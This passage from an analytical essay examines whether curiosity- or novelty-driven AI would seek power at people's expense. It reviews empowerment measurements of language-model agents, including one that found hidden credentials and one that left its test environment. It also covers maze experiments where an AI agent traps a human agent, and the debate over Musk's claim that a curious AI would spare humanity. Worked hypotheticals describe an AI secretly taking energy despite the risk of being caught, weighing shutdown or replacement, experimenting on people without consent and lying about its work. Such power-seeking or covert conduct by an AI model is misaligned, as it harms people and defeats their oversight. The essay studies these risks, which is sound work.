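### Measuring control in language-model agents

Researchers could compare novelty-driven and task-driven agents more easily with a measure of how much control an agent gains. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) developed such a measure for agents that work through text in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. It estimates how much information an agent's action carries about the situation a random number of steps later, averaged over the situations the agent meets.

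Unlike the original definition of empowerment, this measure depends on what the agent actually does. The hub agent that always chose state 7 would score zero on it. The method could therefore miss an agent that gained access to something but didn't use it.

Calculating the quantity exactly is impractical when an agent reads web pages, because the same situation can appear in many different words. Song and colleagues trained a network to give similar descriptions similar codes and estimated the information from those. In two simple games where they could also calculate it directly, the two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put everything in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.)

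In one experiment, agents had to do administrative work for an online shop. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login and put the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o with a short memory found them and logged in in 137 of 182 attempts. The same model without a memory never did, nor did a smaller model. Entering valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, so the minus sign reflects error in the estimate.)

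The login brought no reward of its own, but the agents needed it for their assigned task, so this is a clear example of gaining access as a means to an end. A novelty seeker might well have looked for the same password, since the login opened many new pages. Rerunning the experiment with an instruction to find new pages would be a simple way to compare novelty seekers with agents doing an assigned task.

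Song and colleagues also compared empowerment with measures of variety, such as how many different situations an agent visits, and found that variety was a poor guide to how well agents did their tasks. In a customer-service test, agents using larger models made fewer different requests to the software and did better. Variety had a rank correlation of −0.71 with performance, while empowerment had a correlation of 0.71. These figures are rough because there were only six combinations of model and task area, but they agree with the earlier calculations in which more variety did not mean more control.

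Empowerment estimates can mislead too. In one part of the same test, nearly all attempts failed, and the smaller models made up invalid requests that produced many different error messages. Because the messages depended on the agent's requests, the method counted them as control. An agent rewarded for this estimate might learn to collect error messages.

In a test on a copy of the website Reddit, a model called Qwen left the test environment in 43 of 106 attempts, mostly for the real Reddit. Its estimated empowerment was about as high as that of two other models, although it did badly at the assigned tasks. Leaving gave it access that the experimenters hadn't intended. But Song and colleagues say that the visits to the real site indicate that Qwen confused it with the copy, and many of the other exits led to blank pages or Reddit's help pages. A system can therefore gain access by accident.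 Song and colleagues warn that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is seeking power. They also note that the measure leaves out influence over what other agents believe and decide, which is the kind of control that matters most to people.

### Agents with no task

It would be hard to blame a novelty objective for resource-seeking if language-model agents also tended to seek resources when they had no task. Szeider (2025) takes a first look at how agents behave without a task in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* He ran six models from four companies three times each, for 10 cycles per run. He told each agent, "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each agent could keep notes between cycles and message a human operator, but could not otherwise act on the world.

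In seven of the 18 runs, the agents set themselves projects. In four they ran experiments on their own thinking, and in the other seven they wrote mostly about their own nature. Some models did the same kind of thing in every run. Szeider attributes the patterns to the models' training and does not claim that the agents were conscious.

No agent in the 18 runs asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session. The lack of requests is more informative, because the agents could have asked the operator. In one run, an agent based on OpenAI's o3 had an obvious use for more capabilities. It set out to build up knowledge through continuous exploration, invented a variation on a search method based on ant colonies, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it checked the code by reasoning through it and found four bugs, but it never asked for a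 way to run code.

That agent had given itself a goal close to novelty-seeking and still worked within the limits it had. But 18 runs are too few to rule out that requests for more capabilities are fairly common. If each run had a 15% chance of including one, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. This also assumes the runs are independent, which three runs of the same model probably aren't.

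The setting also gave the agents little reason to ask. They had no accumulating score or shrinking budget, and the notes were enough for most of what they chose to do. The instructions weren't neutral, because they described the agent as designed for continuous exploration. The system could also warn an agent when its reflections became too similar, although Szeider says this rarely happened in such short runs.

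Szeider's set-up would be a good starting point for the missing comparison. An experimenter could give some agents a point for each new idea, others a point for each correct answer to a set of problems, and a third group no score. All three groups could ask the operator for more cycles, more storage or a way to run code. If the agents scored on novelty asked more often than those solving problems, even when extra resources would help both groups equally, that would be evidence that a novelty objective itself encourages agents to acquire resources.

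## Whether a curious AI would expand at people's expense

An agent that asks its operator for more storage is trying to gain resources, but it has no power over an operator who can refuse. Whether people lose anything when an agent gains resources depends partly on how much is spare. Suppose a town can generate 100 megawatts of electricity and its people use 80. An AI that takes 20 leaves everyone as well off as before. If it takes 50, people are 30 short, and if it also decides who gets the rest, they may have to obey it to get electricity.

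Some people expect a curious AI to spare humanity even if it became very powerful. Elon Musk thinks it would find people too interesting to destroy. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed compression progress as a measure of curiosity, thinks it would mostly go into space, because most resources are there.

### Musk's claim

Musk made his claim in July 2023, when he launched the AI company xAI. TechCentral reported that he wanted to make an AI "maximally curious" instead of explicitly programming morality into it. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that such an AI would be "pro-humanity" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". According to another Fortune (2023) report, he also said that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system were probably less interesting than humanity.

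Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in 2026, and the AI business now calls itself SpaceXAI. On its page *Understand the Universe*, the company says it builds AI to "advance human comprehension and capabilities", but it does not claim there that curiosity will make an AI safe. SpaceX also included understanding "the true nature of the universe" in the mission statement for its share sale, according to Fortune (2026).

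Musk still makes the safety argument. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. He argued that by eliminating people, it would gain very few extra robots and lose the information associated with humanity. He described this as probable, not certain.

The argument protects people only if the AI's goal really is curiosity and it keeps finding people more interesting than anything else it could do with the resources they use. For the argument to protect their freedom as well as their lives, leaving people alone must also be the best way to learn about them.

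### More interesting than what?

Musk mostly compares people with rocks. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, objected that an AI might be able to turn people into something more interesting. Musk replied that extra robots would all be identical. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, answered that an AI that cared about variety could make its robots different.

Musk's point about how little the AI would gain is stronger. Suppose an AI's score is the square root of the number of plots of land it uses, plus 0.1 if it can also watch people, who occupy one plot. If the AI already has 999 plots, taking the people's plot would add less than 0.02 and lose the 0.1, so it leaves them alone. If it has only one plot, taking theirs would add 0.41, which outweighs the loss, so it removes them.

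So this argument is strongest for an AI that already has nearly everything it could use, and much weaker while the AI is still small and people hold a large share of it.

### Interesting to a scientist

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk's plan within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He argued that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their experiments usually harm the flies. In his view, a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke at them. He predicted that it would eventually scan everyone, destroy the originals and run simulations that need few resources instead.

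A curious AI might want to experiment on people, because it can't answer every question by observing them. Suppose it notices that people who live near parks are happier. Parks may make people happy, or happy people may choose to live near parks. Moving families at random would help to settle the question. A human researcher would need the families' consent, but curiosity alone gives an AI no reason to ask for it.

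An AI that doubted its simulations of people would need real people to check them against, but it wouldn't need many. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate a percentage to within about 3 points, whether the population is a million or eight billion. An interest in humanity in general is therefore weak protection for most individuals. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book about superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly argue that happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient use of resources for discovering truths.

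Patel pointed out in the interview that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. Chimpanzees in a reserve survive, but they have no say in its borders. Musk also said that he doesn't think humans will control something vastly more intelligent than they are. People could therefore lose nearly all their power even if Musk is right that an AI would protect them.

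A curious AI could also get bored of people. Alexander notes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very contented rats, learned what happened, and gone back to less pleasant experiments. Suppose that watching people gives an AI 8 bits of new information a day at first, that this falls by 2% a year, and that another use of the same resources would give a steady 3 bits a day. After 49 years, watching people would give the AI less information than the alternative.

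The best answer to this is that people keep changing. They write new books and start new quarrels, so an AI needn't run out of things to learn from them, as it would with a fixed puzzle. But whether a stream of outputs stays new depends on the observer, as Hughes and colleagues illustrated with the alien who already understands every aircraft. An AI that learned faster than people changed could, like the alien, find nothing new in them. If keeping people took very few resources, it might still do so in case they became interesting again, though perhaps only in a reserve.

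### Curiosity and the wish to have no questions left

Mowshowitz has a different worry about the goal of understanding the universe. Musk says a curious AI would ask where humanity will go, and Mowshowitz replies that this question is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere".

This depends on how the AI is scored. Suppose a city has eight equally likely futures, or 3 bits of uncertainty. An AI scored on how little uncertainty remains can remove all 3 bits at once by destroying the city. An AI scored on information gain earns 3 bits by waiting to see what happens, and almost nothing by destroying the city, since it already knows what the result would be. The second score fits Musk's argument much better, although "understand the universe" could describe either.

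Alexander doubts that developers could choose between them reliably. Training rewards an AI for acts that look curious, and many different goals would produce those acts. He imagines an AI that discovers Mayan cities, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test of curiosity. But its goal is to be certain about every atom in the solar system, and it would be most certain if the solar system were empty. In a larger-scale version of the noisy-television problem, another AI might prefer random noise to people because noise is more complex.

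Yudkowsky and Soares point to xAI's chatbot, Grok, as a sign of the difficulty. After the company told it not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is good evidence that an instruction can have unintended effects, but we can learn little from it about curiosity in particular, because Grok was answering questions, not exploring.

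As a partial answer, Musk said in the 2026 interview that he wants tools that let engineers trace an AI's mistakes, including attempts at deception, to their origin. He also wants to test the AI's ideas against physical reality, which nobody can fake. Patel pointed out that an AI could design a working rocket engine and still lie to people about what it had done.

Alexander's alternative is to build an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people, whereas an AI with curiosity as its fixed goal might ignore the request. This would keep power with humans, though possibly with very few of them. Musk had said that programming morality into an AI raises the question of whose morality to use, and a similar problem applies here because someone has to decide whose orders the AI follows.

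### Would it go to space instead?

Schmidhuber expects most AIs to be more interested in space than in life on Earth, so his forecast doesn't require people to be especially interesting. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 Scientific American essay, he wrote that space is hostile to humans but suits robots, and that life on Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. Some AIs would stay fascinated with life, at least until they fully understood it, but self-copying robot factories would spread from the asteroid belt through the solar system and then the galaxy.

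An AI that could use all of the sun's output would give up less than a billionth of it by leaving Earth's share alone, so it might spare Earth even if it cared about people only slightly. VoiceRank reports, in its summary of a later podcast interview, that Schmidhuber dismisses fears of conflict and expects AI scientists to protect life because they will be fascinated by their own origins.

He is less reassuring about who will be in charge. In his 2017 essay, he expects people to play no significant part in the spread of intelligence and AIs with partly conflicting goals to compete intensely. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says these goals will often conflict with human goals too, and that the availability of physical resources will help decide which goals prevail.

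The forecast also begins at a point that AI hasn't reached. SpaceXAI trains Grok at a computing centre in South Memphis, where it planned to install a million specialised chips by 2026. Such centres draw on resources that people also use. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk wants data centres in space partly because electricity and other resources cost so much on Earth, and that he estimated space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. Mowshowitz doesn't believe Musk's estimate, and cites a forecasting site that gave it a 19% chance of coming true.

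During this early period, plentiful resources in space could be a reason to take more on Earth. Suppose an AI needs 1,000 units of energy to build its first factory in space. Its owners allow it 50 units a year, so the factory takes 20 years. If it takes another 50 a year from other people, the factory takes 10. But there is some risk that people will catch it and stop it for good. If nearly all its score will come from its years in space, and each of those years is worth the same, the highest risk it should accept depends on its horizon:

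| Horizon | Years in space if it waits | Years in space if it takes the energy | Highest risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 5 | 15 | 67% |
| 100 years | 80 | 90 | 11% |
| 1,000 years | 980 | 990 | 1% |

A very patient AI would hardly risk anything for a ten-year head start, which supports Schmidhuber's view. This result doesn't depend on how much energy space provides, because the AI reaches space under both options. But a fixed penalty would deter the AI less if it could gain more in space.

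But waiting may also be risky. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the owners will shut the AI down, or that a rival will replace it, before it finishes the factory by honest means. With a horizon of 1,000 years, it should now accept a risk of up to about 16% to finish sooner. Schmidhuber's competing AIs would be more likely to take such a risk, because each would have a reason to hurry before the others arrived.

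An AI might also get the energy without taking it from anyone. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Pakaluk's *Read the Prospectus*, includes a plan to "harness the Sun" to power a truth-seeking AI. If the owners carry this out, the AI will gain enormous resources because people chose to provide them. Whether people could later take them back is a separate question.

### Two agents in a maze

Conflict over resources doesn't require hostile goals. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in a series of posts on instrumental convergence, tested this with simulated pairs of agents. One stood for a human and the other for a powerful AI. Their method had four steps:

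1. Give the human agent a random goal and train it to pursue that goal alone in a maze.
2. Freeze its behaviour, and train the AI agent to pursue its own random goal with the human agent present.
3. Repeat this for many pairs of unrelated goals.
4. For each pair of positions in the maze, calculate how well each agent could do on average. This is its power, in much the same sense that Turner and colleagues use the word.

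The maze had 31 cells, which gave 961 pairs of positions. The human agent had the most power when it stood at a junction and the AI agent was at a dead end. The AI agent also had the most power at junctions, but its power depended little on where the human agent stood. Across all the pairs, one agent tended to have less power where the other had more, although their goals were unrelated. When Harris and Suo gave both agents the same goals in a smaller grid, this conflict disappeared.

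They then added a rule that the agents couldn't occupy the same cell, so one could block the other. The rule reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both did better by keeping out of each other's way, but it made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse. A far-sighted AI agent had the most power where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly as they lengthened the horizon.

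The trap is a small example of power over someone else. But the experiments measured how valuable each position was, not how often agents set traps, and the human agent could never learn to respond. Harris and Suo describe the results as anecdotal examples from a small part of a large space of possible experiments.

The way the goals were designed may also explain some of the conflict. Each random goal gave a separate reward to every pair of positions, so the human agent's rewards changed completely whenever the AI agent moved, even though the two agents' goals were unrelated. If a program is rewarded only for its own strings, where people are doesn't affect its reward unless they can switch it off or use the computers it needs.

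### A novelty seeker in the maze

The average over random goals doesn't show what a novelty seeker would do, for the reason that Thorstad gave about permutations. The same maze can be used to check directly. Suppose an AI earns a point each time it sees a new combination of its own position and a person's, and the two can't share a cell. The number of combinations available depends on who decides where the person goes:

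| Arrangement | Cells the person uses | Combinations the AI can see |
|---|---|---|
| The AI locks the person in a dead end | 2 | 58 |
| The person moves freely but keeps to five favourite cells | 5 | 150 |
| The AI makes the person go everywhere | 31 | 930 |

With a long horizon, this AI wouldn't trap the person, because a trapped person soon becomes familiar. This is the part of Musk's argument that is correct. But the AI would do better by moving the person around, so its interest in variety doesn't amount to respect for the person's choices. If it counted only its own positions, the person would be irrelevant or an obstacle.

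On these figures, the AI does better by leaving people free only if free people do things that it couldn't have arranged. If the person in the maze could build new rooms that the AI couldn't design, and would build them only when left alone, the AI would have a reason to leave the person alone. That reason would weaken as the AI became better at designing rooms itself.
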